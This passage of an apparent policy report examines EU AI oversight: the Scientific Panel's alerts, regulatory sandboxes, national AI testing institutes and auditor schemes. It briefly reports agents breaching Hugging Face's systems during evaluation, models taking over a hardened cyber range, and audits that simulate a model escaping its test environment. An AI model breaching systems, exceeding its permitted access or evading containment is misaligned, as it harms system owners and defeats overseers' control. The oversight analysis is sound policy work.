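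Panel members whom the Commission appoints to evaluate a model can receive much deeper access than a rapporteur who asks for documents. The Commission decides whom to appoint and when, so the panel cannot start its own investigation this way. If an evaluation could compromise a member's impartiality in another panel task, the Commission must give that task to somebody else.

A provider facing a fine can examine the evidence, but not the panel's internal documents and correspondence, so members can discuss a company's model frankly without expecting its lawyers to read their messages. The European Commission may still disclose information it needs to prove an infringement.

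### What the Commission must publish

The panel's Secretariat consists of staff from the AI Office and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service. It must publish:

- members' names, CVs and declarations of interest, confidentiality and commitment
- the panel's rules of procedure
- the panel's opinions and recommendations
- who took part in hearings and what the hearings concluded

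The Secretariat can withhold an opinion or recommendation if publication would reveal confidential business information, trade secrets or the "strategic interests of the Union". The last exception is vague. It might cover an opinion about a model that European armed forces use, but not one that merely criticised the AI Office.

Qualified alerts are not on the list. There are good reasons to keep some of them secret, at least until the provider has fixed the problem. But the omission means the panel could issue an alert, and the Office could close it, without the public learning of either.

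### The objection that the panel only advises

Legally, the panel is largely just another advisory committee, because the AI Office can refuse to obtain documents and can close an alert. Under Article 90, the Commission "may" use its powers after an alert, but it has no duty to. Recital 163 describes alerts that "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations", but recitals help to interpret the law and do not create duties of their own.

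The panel also depends on the Commission to organise it. The Commission appoints the Chair after the panel recommends someone, and the panel can adopt rules of procedure only if the Secretariat proposes them and agrees to them. Members take no instructions, but the AI Office helps run a panel that may later find that the Office missed a danger.

Some discretion is nevertheless reasonable. Measures against a model can cost a company a great deal of money, and the Commission has to defend them in court. The panel does not. If every alert led to a full investigation, 31 experts could also commit much of the Office's small staff to a suspicion that turned out to be wrong. The better test of the scheme is whether the Office has to explain itself when it declines to act. The European Commission's 2025 rules on the panel and its 2026 rules on fines contain different duties for different decisions:

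| Decision | Duty to explain | Others involved or informed |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing the panel's request for documents | Reasons to the panel | AI Board, through regular reports |
| Refusing a national authority's request for help | Reasons to the authority | None stated |
| Closing proceedings that could lead to a fine | Formal decision | A downstream provider whose complaint led to the proceedings can comment first |
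| Closing a qualified alert | None stated | None stated |

The panel's strongest protections apply when it asks for documents. The Office has to give reasons for a refusal, and the AI Board receives regular reports on requests and decisions. If the Office kept refusing requests, the member states' representatives on the Board would notice and could ask why.

The rules on alerts are weaker. The Office must evaluate an alert and reach a decision, which it does not have to do when a scientist writes to it independently. But the implementing regulation does not require the Office to give reasons for closing an alert or to publish the closure. This is odd, because the Office must explain a refusal to request a document, and an alert has the support of most of the panel. The panel would presumably see that an alert had been closed, since the secure interface has a function for closing them. The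 Office's duty to inform the Board applies when it takes measures, so it need not tell the Board about an alert it closes.

While the rules were still a draft, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties objected in its *Submission to the European Commission on the establishment of the Scientific Panel* that they set no deadlines for the Office to process the panel's requests and did not make the Office's decisions public. The council wanted the Commission to publish the decisions and the reasons for them on a dedicated webpage, without harming ongoing work. The final regulation sets the two-week deadlines but does not provide for the webpage. Publishing the reasons after a delay, with dangerous details removed, would still let the Office close an alert but would give it an incentive to do so carefully.

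A public warning could make up for some of this weakness. In September 2026 the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a separate body of 40 experts, published an assessment of how OpenAI's agents breached the AI company Hugging Face's systems while the agents were being evaluated. The panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) announced the assessment as world leaders gathered in New York. Less than three weeks later the EU's panel held a special meeting about loss-of-control incidents, although the incidents themselves may have prompted it more than the UN's warning did.

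The EU panel's best way to warn the public is to issue an opinion, because the Secretariat must publish it unless an exception applies. The Actuarial Association of Europe (AAE, 2024) had asked whether the panel could issue opinions without review by the AI Office. The final regulation does not mention such a review, and it allows members to start tasks on their own initiative. In the hospital example, the panel could base an opinion on its member's own tests, but it would have to leave out details that would help an attacker and could not quote the provider's confidential documents. If the Office had closed the alert without explanation, it would find it harder to stay silent after an opinion from the same experts was published.

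Established EU expert bodies also advise without making the final decision. The scientific panels of the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) assess food risks, and the Commission and member states generally decide what to allow. A panel can therefore be useful in an advisory role, but its advice carries more weight if companies and governments cannot easily dismiss its experts as biased. *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026) describes EFSA's rules as a model for the independence of outside evaluators of AI. EFSA's experts must declare investments, jobs, consultancy, research funding, intellectual property and other interests from the preceding five years, and EFSA publishes the declarations.

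Members of the AI panel must also publish their interests, including relevant ones of close family members. But the implementing regulation does not specify how many years the declaration must cover, and its explicit ban on working for a provider applies only during a member's term. Uuk conceded that AI is a newer and smaller field than food safety, and that very strict rules could exclude many of the people who understand the models. Looser rules, however, make it easier for a company to attack an alert by pointing to an expert's past employer.

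The Commission announced the panel's 60 members on 1 June 2026, so the panel has had little time to show whether the Office will listen to it. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November, reports that members contributed questions to the Office's requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic, so the Office has used the panel's expertise without waiting for an alert. Neither that report nor the Commission's page on the panel, last updated on 5 November, mentions a qualified alert. There was no public sign by early December 2026 that the panel had issued one, but it may have done so confidentially, since the Commission does not have to publish alerts.

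## The case for regulatory sandboxes: supervised trials before release

In a regulatory sandbox, a company approaches the authority to find out how the law applies to a product it is still building, whereas the AI Office and the Scientific Panel often have to get information from a company that would rather keep it. Supporters argue that the company learns what the authority expects before committing to a design, and that the authority sees the technology at work before having to judge it. The EU AI Act's *Recital 139* gives both as reasons for sandboxes.

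Legal certainty matters because many duties for high-risk systems leave room for interpretation. For example, a provider must design its system so that people can oversee it effectively. Suppose the software firm that builds a tool for sorting job applications on Mistral's model is a Belgian company with 40 employees. It may not know whether a recruiter must read every application the tool rejects or only a sample. A lawyer can give an opinion, but the authority that later inspects the tool may disagree. In a sandbox, the firm can ask an authority directly.

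Supporters present sandboxes as a way to help companies comply with the rules without relaxing them. Hidalgo (2026) made this case in *Qué es un 'sandbox', la infraestructura que Europa necesita*, which argued for a common European network of sandboxes to improve that support. Hidalgo directs AI policy work at Adigital, a Spanish association of digital companies, so the argument comes from an industry that would receive the support.

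The authority's gain is harder to measure. A company that has released a product will usually show an inspector the version that works. In a sandbox, officials can also see the earlier versions, the failed tests and the fixes that made something else worse, while the product is still easy to change. This only partly addresses Collingridge's dilemma, because a trial with a few hundred users will not reveal what happens when millions of people rely on the product.

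Officials also need enough expertise to understand what they see. The appliedAI Institute's *Policy Brief AI Regulatory Sandbox* describes sandboxes as part of more adaptable, evidence-based regulation, but it recommends interdisciplinary teams, a separate resource plan and close work with outside experts. Without these, officials would learn mostly from the company, which could choose what to tell them.

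### How a company gets in

The procedure is governed by the EU AI Act's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*, as amended by the Omnibus, and by Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/2487, which the Commission adopted on 10 November 2026 so that sandboxes would work the same way across the EU. Europalov's *KI-forordningen* (2026), a Norwegian page on EU law, reprints the implementing regulation's recitals. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation* (2025) is an earlier draft released for public comment. Its time limits and lists of documents show how the Commission expected the procedure to run.

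According to Newmoney's *ΕΕ*, a Greek news report on the adopted regulation, the Belgian firm can apply only if its tool is not yet on the market or if it is changing an existing tool enough to need a new assessment. Under the draft, it could apply together with a customer, such as an employment agency that wants to use the tool.

The authority then compares the applications. According to the recitals on Europalov, it considers:

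- whether the project raises a real legal or practical difficulty
- how much the authority and others in the sector could learn from it
- its benefit to the public and to EU policy
- how mature the proposal is, given the authority's capacity
- how innovative the system is

The firm did not build its own model, but a new use of existing technology can still qualify as innovative. The second criterion may be more of a problem, because an authority that has already supervised three recruitment tools will probably learn less from a fourth. Authorities may also concentrate on particular sectors for a time, so the firm could apply in a year when its country favours health and energy.

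In March 2026, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, objected to the draft's use of a proposal's "economic viability" as a criterion. In its *Formal comments on the draft Commission Implementing Regulation*, the EDPS said that authorities might find this impossible to assess and that the AI Act does not mention it. The adopted recitals refer to maturity but not to economic viability.

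The draft gave authorities up to three months to tell applicants the result. Rejected applicants can appeal. According to the adopted recitals, the appeal should include the right to be heard, to see the file and to receive reasons.

Public authorities and small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs), which in EU law have fewer than 250 employees, take part free of charge. The sandbox's operators can still recover exceptional costs if they warn the participant in advance. Larger companies may have to pay the actual cost of the service. SMEs also get priority if they meet the criteria and have a registered office or branch in the EU.

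Newmoney reports that a company from outside the EU must pay the fees and appoint a representative in the EU who takes responsibility for its compliance. A large American developer could easily afford this, but the sandbox's terms are clearly designed for a different kind of company.

### The sandbox plan and the trial

Once the authority has accepted the firm, the two agree on a sandbox plan. The European Commission's draft required the plan to state an end date, the objectives, the legal duties under examination, any use of personal data, and the safeguards. Where the risks justified it, the plan also had to explain how the firm would report serious incidents.

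For the recruitment tool, the plan might cover two duties, data quality and human oversight, over six months. In the first three months, the firm would run the tool on old applications whose outcomes it knows. In the next three, an employment agency would use it on real vacancies, with a recruiter reading every application the tool rejects. The authority could then compare the recruiter's decisions with the tool's and advise the firm whether checking a sample of these rejections would be enough.

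The second stage is a test in real-world conditions. Under *Article 58* of the EU AI Act, the authority and the participant must agree on specific terms and safeguards for such a test, to protect fundamental rights, health and safety. The recruiter's check is one such safeguard, because without it an applicant could be wrongly turned down for a job through an error that the trial is meant to find.

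During the trial, the authority guides the firm and helps it identify risks and judge whether its countermeasures work. The Europalov recitals encourage authorities to offer test facilities or refer participants to existing ones. They also allow notified bodies, the organisations that member states authorise to check certain products before sale, to take part. A notified body that has followed the trial should need less time to understand the system later.

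Job applications contain personal data, so the national data-protection authority must be involved in the sandbox and supervise how the trial handles that data. Germany has already tried this arrangement in a pilot that the state of Hesse ran with the federal data-protection commissioner and the Federal Network Agency (Ministerium für Digitalisierung und Innovation des Landes Hessen, *Abschlussbericht KI-Reallabor*, 2026).

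A data-protection authority's involvement in a sandbox does not make every use of data lawful. Article 59 of the AI Act contains special rules for reusing personal data in a sandbox to develop certain systems in the public interest. Other participants still need a legal basis under ordinary data-protection law, such as the consent of the people concerned. The EDPS asked the Commission to state this in a recital, to prevent uncertainty and differences between countries. The adopted recitals do not state it, but the requirement still applies. A small firm could easily assume, however, that an authority that has approved its sandbox plan has also approved its use of old job applications.

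Suppose the trial shows that the tool ranks applicants lower if they have taken parental leave. Article 57 of the EU AI Act requires adequate mitigation of any significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The firm might retrain the tool to ignore gaps in employment and test it again. If no mitigation works, the authority can temporarily or permanently suspend the test or the firm's participation.

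According to Newmoney, the adopted regulation requires authorities to report both suspensions and terminations to the AI Office without undue delay and to give reasons. The EDPS had complained that the draft mixed up the two terms, leaving it unclear whether a temporary halt had to be reported. These reports are useful to the AI Office because several suspensions in different countries could point to a fault in one underlying model.

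### What a participant gets

At the end, the authority writes an exit report on what the firm did, the results and the lessons. If the firm asks, the authority also provides written proof of the activities the firm completed successfully. The draft gave the authority two months to deliver the report, which had to explain how the participants resolved the main legal questions and record any serious incidents.

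The firm's legal position has three parts.

The first is protection from fines. If the firm keeps to the plan and the terms of participation, and follows the authority's guidance in good faith, authorities cannot impose administrative fines on it for infringing the AI Act. The protection extends to another law, such as data-protection law, only if the authority responsible for that law actively supervised the system in the sandbox and gave guidance on compliance.

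This protection is narrower than it looks. The AI Act already exempts most development and testing before release, so the main benefit is for tests in real-world conditions, which the exemption does not cover. The sums at stake may also be modest. For an SME, the maximum fine for most infringements is €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is lower. If the Belgian firm has a turnover of €4 million, the most it could pay is:

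0.03 × €4 million = €120,000

A large company faces the higher of the two limits, so the protection is worth more to it. Article 57 does not specify whether the protection continues after a firm leaves the sandbox, when the firm may still be relying on the guidance it received there.

Second, the firm remains liable for damage to other people. A job applicant who suffers unlawful discrimination during the trial can sue, even if the firm followed all the authority's instructions. This puts the cost of an accident on the company that hopes to profit from the product, although it may surprise a firm that saw the authority as a partner in the trial.

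Third, a firm with an exit report must still carry out the ordinary conformity assessment, which checks that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. The report does not license the firm to sell the product, and it gives no presumption of conformity. However, notified bodies and the authorities that police the market must take it "positively into account" and speed up the assessment "to a reasonable extent".

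How much this helps depends on the product. The maker of an AI system for a medical device often needs a notified body's approval, so a faster assessment could let it start selling sooner. The provider of a recruitment tool normally assesses its own system, so there is no outside assessment to speed up. The exit report would help the Belgian firm mainly if an authority questioned the tool after release.

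### Whether companies will want to take part

While most harmonised standards are missing, the guidance an authority gives in a sandbox may be the best evidence a company can get of what the law requires. The first standard appeared only in October 2026. The guidance will probably become less valuable as more standards appear, because a firm can gain a presumption of conformity by following a harmonised standard, without showing officials an unfinished product.

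Confidentiality is another worry. Authorities must protect trade secrets, but Article 57 leaves their powers of supervision and correction intact. The draft also required the sandbox authority to give further information about a former participant's system to market authorities that asked for it. If a company disclosed a weakness in its product, investigators could therefore use that information later. The protection from fines reduces this risk during the trial, but a cautious lawyer might still advise the company to fix the problem before applying, which would leave the authority with less to learn from the trial.

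Spain's experience suggests that some companies want the help anyway. Its pilot sandbox attracted 44 applications, according to Infobae's *El Gobierno concluye con éxito el primer 'sandbox' de inteligencia artificial* (2026). The Spanish government called sandboxes very effective at reducing uncertainty in its own report, according to Infobae's *Once empresas someten sistemas de IA de alto riesgo* (2026). The participants had an unusual chance to learn about a law before its main duties applied.

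Companies whose national sandbox opens only at the deadline, 2 August 2027, will have less time. According to Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026), the rules for high-risk systems in areas such as employment apply from 2 December 2027. If the Belgian firm applied on the first day and the authority took the full three months the draft allowed, the firm would get an answer on 2 November. It would then have one month for the plan and the trial before the rules applied. The exit report could take two months after the trial. Makers of AI for regulated products have until August 2028, which is more realistic.

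Countries can avoid the pressure by opening their sandboxes early, and not every country has to build its own. A member state can set up a joint sandbox with others or join an existing one, provided that its companies get equivalent access. Sharing a sandbox is probably the better choice for a small country with few AI specialists.

### Who else gets to learn

The supporters' second argument depends on knowledge reaching more people than the officials who ran the trial, but Article 57 lets the provider limit who sees the exit report. The Commission and the AI Board may read it only if the provider agrees, and it becomes public only if the provider and the national authority both explicitly agree. A company whose trial went badly has an obvious reason to refuse, although its report might be the most instructive.

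Other rules soften this. National authorities must send the AI Office and the Board annual reports covering incidents, best practices and lessons, and must put the reports or abstracts of them online. The European Commission's draft also presumed that information could be disclosed unless the sandbox plan marked it as confidential, and it would have let an authority publish the main findings of an exit report without confidential details. The EDPS asked whether this power to publish was meant for cases where the participant had refused to publish the full report. If so, it would be a sensible compromise, since the lessons are more useful to other firms and authorities than the company's name.

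How governments divide up sandboxes also affects what regulators learn. A recruitment tool and a diagnostic system may run on the same foundation model, and both may hallucinate, presenting something false as fact. Regulators in an employment sandbox might find that the recruitment tool invents qualifications, while those in a health sandbox find that the diagnostic system invents symptoms. Both groups would see a fault in a product, but they might not trace it to the shared model.

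For this reason, the EDPS recommended combining sector-specific sandboxes with technology-specific ones. It warned that purely sectoral pilots might reveal only the "surface manifestation of a risk" and not its structural cause. The adopted recitals describe sandboxes for sectors, regions and groups of countries, but not for technologies. Authorities may still learn from one another through the Board, but only if someone notices that the two faults are similar.

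### A sandbox at the AI Office

The AI Office is better placed to make that connection because it supervises both models and systems. The Omnibus allows it to open an EU-level sandbox for the systems it supervises under Article 75(1). It would have to work closely with national authorities, especially where a trial touched on other EU laws. The Office can decide not to open a sandbox, and the Act sets no deadline for doing so.

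The Office's sandbox must give priority to SMEs and to small mid-cap enterprises, which are somewhat larger. The Decoder's *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity* puts the limits for the companies that gained better access at 750 employees and €150 million in revenue.

This priority fits poorly with the sandbox's scope, because few small firms build both a foundation model and a product on it, or run a very large online platform. A European start-up that trained a modest model and sold an assistant built on it could qualify, but the Belgian firm could not, because it builds on another company's model. If the Office wants to learn about the most advanced systems, it will need to reserve places for the large companies, despite their lower priority.

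### Guidance or exemption

Authorities running an EU AI sandbox explain the rules to participating companies and can use whatever discretion the law gives them to support innovation, but they cannot exempt participants from the AI Act. In many other sandboxes, the government suspends a rule during the trial.

The EU accepts that approach outside the AI Act. On 4 December 2026, the member states agreed on a Council recommendation with common principles for all kinds of regulatory sandboxes. The Brussels Times reports that it allows temporary exemptions from specific legal requirements and calls for procedures to stop experiments that fail or could cause harm. National rules could also cover liability, intellectual property, confidential information and how a product moves from the trial to the market. The recommendation encourages cross-border sandboxes and joint guidance on how to evaluate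 results.

On 9 September, the Commission proposed the non-binding Council recommendation together with a planned European Innovation Act. Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, called the proposal a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up. On that reading, a trial can help a company comply and also show legislators that a rule is unnecessary. But a national government cannot use the recommendation to suspend the AI Act, which is an EU regulation and contains no such exemption.

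American states have gone further. Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act of 2024 allows a state office to sign "regulatory mitigation" agreements, which can reduce a company's fines or give it time to correct a breach before any penalty. In January 2026 Utah announced an agreement with Doctronic, whose AI system renews certain prescriptions for patients with chronic conditions without a doctor deciding each case. Doctors were to review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine.

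Texas created its sandbox through the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026. The state may not punish participants for breaking rules it has waived for the test, but the act's own prohibitions still apply. Participants must report every quarter on how their system performs and how they are limiting its risks.

Senator Ted Cruz proposed a federal version, the SANDBOX Act, in September 2025. Under the bill, companies would apply to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy for a two-year waiver of federal rules, renewable up to four times:

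2 + (4 × 2) = 10 years

An agency that failed to answer in time would count as having no objection. This would prevent delay, but an understaffed agency could lose the power to enforce a rule because nobody had read the application.

The British government proposed its AI Growth Lab in October 2025. Companies would test products under supervision, with temporary changes to existing rules. Some protections, including safety and workers' rights, could not be relaxed. If a trial succeeded, the government could make the rule changes permanent.

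| Scheme | Legal basis | What the company gets | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI sandbox | AI Act; due in each member state by August 2027 | Guidance, and no AI Act fines if it follows the plan and guidance | Set in the plan |
| Utah | State law of 2024 | Agreed relief, such as lower fines or time to correct a breach | 12 months, extendable once by 12 |
| Texas | State law in force since January 2026 | No state penalties for breaking waived rules | 36 months, with possible extension |
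| SANDBOX Act | Federal bill of September 2025 | Waiver or change of federal rules | Two years, renewable up to ten |
| AI Growth Lab | UK proposal of October 2025 | Temporary changes to rules | Time-limited |

A waiver attracts companies more than guidance does, and it also lets regulators test whether a legal requirement is needed. If the law requires a doctor to approve every renewal, no trial that obeys the law will show whether patients would be just as safe without that step. Utah's agreement can produce some evidence on this. But patients bear part of the risk, and an office that has publicly backed a trial may be slow to admit that it went wrong.

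Waivers also attract only companies that a rule is holding back. Most of the federal rules that the SANDBOX Act would cover concern sectors such as medicine, finance and transport, so the most likely applicants are firms with products in those sectors. Developers of foundation models would gain more from a waiver of their duties under the AI Act. But those duties are among the AI Office's main sources of information about the models, so a sandbox that suspended them would leave the office less informed.

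## The case for other sources of expertise: testing institutes, auditors and international panels

Members of the EU's Scientific Panel keep their ordinary jobs, and a regulatory sandbox shows officials one product at a time. People who doubt this is enough would rather officials got technical knowledge from government institutes that test models full-time, private auditors who examine the companies, or international panels that assess the evidence for all governments. Most of them argue about British, American or UN policy rather than the AI Act, but their arguments are also relevant to the EU's choice of tools.

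### Full-time testers in London and Washington

The UK created its AI Security Institute (AISI) in November 2023. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts ten other countries with similar bodies. AISI's job advertisement for a *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems* describes governments as "critical for advanced AI going well" and the institute as the best-funded team in the field, with direct lines to the prime minister's office.

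Supporters also value its independence. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column from September 2026, points out that a state-backed tester has no commercial conflicts of interest. AISI itself has none, but the British government is less detached. According to *Budget Bytes*, a summary of the October budget by the industry association techUK, OpenAI and Anthropic will give a separate government biosecurity programme up to £200 million in model credits and access, which gives ministers a reason to stay on good terms with both companies.

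Specialists can join a government without leaving research for good. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told Congress that the American testing centre should recruit talented people for "tours of duty", according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A researcher could then test models full-time for a year or two and return to a laboratory before their knowledge became outdated. Kratsios conceded that this takes money, because private companies pay them much more.

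The American centre began as the AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because the Trump administration prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". It is much smaller than AISI:

| | UK institute (AISI) | US centre (CAISSI) |
|---|---|---|
| Belongs to | A government department | The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department |
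| Annual budget | About £66 million | $10 million |
| Additional money | £120 million announced in October 2026 | $10 million loan over two years |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff | Less than a third of AISI's total |
| Power to demand a model | None | None |
| Access | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements |

Estimates of the gap differ. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) puts the American budget at about an eighth of the British one, while Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* gives AISI almost six times as much. Transformer counts half of the loan as this year's money:

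$10 million + ($10 million ÷ 2) = $15 million

Congress has not written the centre's duties into law. The AI Security and Innovation Act, a bill that has passed a House committee, would do so and provide $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, believes the centre needs about $100 million.

Both bodies test models before release under agreements with the developers. The US centre signed its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, the centre had renegotiated both by May 2026, when it added agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence* page lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as the risks the centre should focus on.

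### Five months' work on one test

On 1 December 2026 AISI published the results of Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range to date. A cyber range is an isolated test environment that imitates an organisation's computer network, so testers can watch an attack without harming anybody.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the range, which AISI built with the American security firm SpecterOps as the network of a fictional research company. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its defences. The network had separate zones for corporate, management and research computers, with encrypted or signed internal traffic and automated protection on individual machines. Each model started on a computer that could reach the network but had no login for it. Its goal was to take over the research zone by recovering the stored, scrambled form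 of the administrator's password.

The designers of earlier ranges planted a weakness for the model to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that Zero Energy had no planted weakness, so a model had to discover its own way in.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The newer GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed, with a median time of 42.6 hours and a median cost of $429. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, and the fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Its median time was 15.4 hours and its median cost was $168.

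Twelve successes out of 12 do not prove that the model always succeeds. A model with a true success rate of 78% would still do this about one time in 20:

0.78^12 ≈ 0.05

The rate is probably at least that high, which is alarming enough for an attack that costs less than $200.

Some conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their safeguards against cyberattacks, no human defenders were watching the network, and the software lacked the latest security updates. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines, so the test was easier than AISI intended. But AISI regards the results as a lower bound on what the models can do, because better tools, a larger budget or a human guide could have helped them. The router mistake matters least for the comparison between models, since GPT-5.6 Sol presumably faced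 the same router and still failed.

AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the range, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). A panel of professors working in their spare time probably could not have done this. A regulatory sandbox would probably not have produced the result either, because companies use sandboxes to test products for their intended use, with safeguards on. The NCSC responded to the findings at once, advising British organisations to treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

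### Access that depends on goodwill

AISI could not have run the test if OpenAI had refused. Cavanaugh and Camilleri consider the institute highly effective but point out that it has no legal power to make companies share their models.

Companies can share a great deal when they cooperate. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that it had given government researchers access to its systems at several stages of development, along with internal security information, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. The company changed its defences in response to their findings.

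A year later Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI first, although comparable American organisations got access. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* adds that British officials feared a wider protectionist shift. Later that month the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until American officials had reviewed them. A senior American official defended the request to Politico by saying "they're American companies", according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

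In October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but he did not promise that this would last. He said a country that relies on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (*UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, The Indian Express). Other countries have the same worry. *US Mythos restrictions unsettle AI safety institutes, South Korean official says* (Yoo, 2026) reports that delegates from several national institutes asked Washington in July for earlier warning of such restrictions.

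The US centre is closer to the companies but has less influence than its position suggests. Transformer notes that neither the companies nor other parts of the government have to listen to it. The centre appears to have tested one of two Anthropic models days before the administration imposed export controls on them, but its findings seem to have had little effect on the decision. The White House had removed the centre's new director in April after four days in the job, and the centre had no permanent head in November. In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

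Transformer also reports that in June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its model assessments. NIST still published one on 23 July, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study of a Chinese model. The government's framework for voluntary model reviews is not public, although a group of AI policy advocates called for its release in a letter to President Trump, the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026).

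Defenders of voluntary access can point out that companies have reasons to cooperate. Companies get skilled testing of their products, and they avoid embarrassment when a government finds a weakness before criminals do. The system cards (published safety reports) for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found. OpenAI also let AISI test GPT-6 Astra before release, even as access to Anthropic's newest model was in doubt.

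The institutes do not need permission to test open-weight models, which anyone can download. AISI's reporting suggests that these models trail the best closed ones by four to six months. If American companies shut AISI out, it could still study similar capabilities about half a year later. Its findings would help people defend themselves but would come too late to change the closed model before its release.

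Even full access does not guarantee a safe product, and AISI cannot order a company to fix the problems it finds. The MP Anneliese Dodds told Parliament that AISI's pre-release work did not prevent xAI's Grok from producing over three million sexualised images, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*. She asked whether it was time to review the voluntary approach. The minister replied that existing law already made some of the images illegal.

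The AI Office could supply the power that AISI lacks. By May 2026 AISI had tested Anthropic's Mythos, while the Commission was still negotiating for access, The Decoder reported in *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. Since August the Commission has been able to demand access to a model, but it still needs good tests to run. AISI could share its test designs without revealing any company's secrets. The British government promised in April to publish best practice on evaluating models, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026).

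The Scientific Panel could also attach AISI's published results to a qualified alert. Unpublished results would be harder to share because AISI's staff work under strict non-disclosure agreements. The EU and the UK would probably need the companies' consent, or new terms in the testing agreements, before AISI could pass on what it learns about an unreleased model.

### Auditors and the White House accord

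Private firms can pay higher salaries than governments can, and a company may show its own auditor more than it would show an official. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested that AI companies embed independent evaluators to check that they develop models safely. Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman have promoted the work of outside evaluation firms.

One such firm, Irregular, tested GPT-6 Astra's hacking abilities on real software and hardware. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 63% of the easy challenges, compared with 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra solved 30% of the medium challenges and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 15% and 17% for Sol. Neither model solved any in the most difficult class. The difficulty labels are evidently rough, since both models did better on hard challenges than on medium ones. Still, Irregular and AISI both found a large improvement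 from Sol to Astra using different tests, which makes each result more believable.

On 29 September 2026 six companies promised to use outside auditors when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. They were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI (the White House's later list names another Musk company, SpaceX, in its place). As Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* explains, each company should have:

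- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use
- an internal team that checks whether these controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that checks them again
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

Unlike a model evaluation, this kind of audit tests a company's safeguards. Suppose a company has an alarm that should go off when a model tries to leave its test environment. An evaluator would find out whether the model can escape, while an auditor might simulate an escape to see whether the alarm goes off and how quickly anyone responds. The audit result therefore wouldn't show whether the model is dangerous.

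The accord originally had no deadlines. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies agreed in December to hire their auditors and form their internal teams by the end of the year. They have until 31 January 2027 to put minimum internal standards for their technical controls in place, and they aim to hold the first board committee meetings by the same date. Each company must therefore choose its auditor at least a month before the deadline for the standards that the auditor is supposed to check. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

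The accord is voluntary. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The accord does not appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, and the companies will develop standards together at regular meetings.

*The Great American AI Act discussion draft* (2026), by Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would give auditors a firmer legal basis. According to Transformer, the US centre would license and oversee "independent verification organizations", and the leading developers would have to hire one. Developers would not have to follow its recommendations. Obernolte and Trahan have not introduced the bill as a whole, and most Democrats objected to how far the draft would override state laws.

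### Who pays the auditor

A company that hires its own auditor can also replace it. An auditor who writes a harsh report may lose the contract, and other AI companies may be less willing to hire them. The Associated Press reports that the companies can also limit evaluators' access or do without their evaluations. Because there are only a handful of large developers to work for, an auditing firm that offended several of them would struggle to stay in business.

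Supporters can answer that financial auditors are also paid by the companies they audit, but the law requires listed companies to have an audit and a public body inspects the auditors. The United States created its inspection body in 2002, after auditors had approved the misleading accounts of the energy company Enron. Auditors also need a licence, so a firm that approves everything to keep its clients may be barred from the whole market.

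This reply works much better for the draft bill than for the accord, which has no licences or inspections. The board committee offers some protection, since the auditor reports to it as well as to the managers. But directors also have a duty to the company and may not welcome a report that delays a profitable model.

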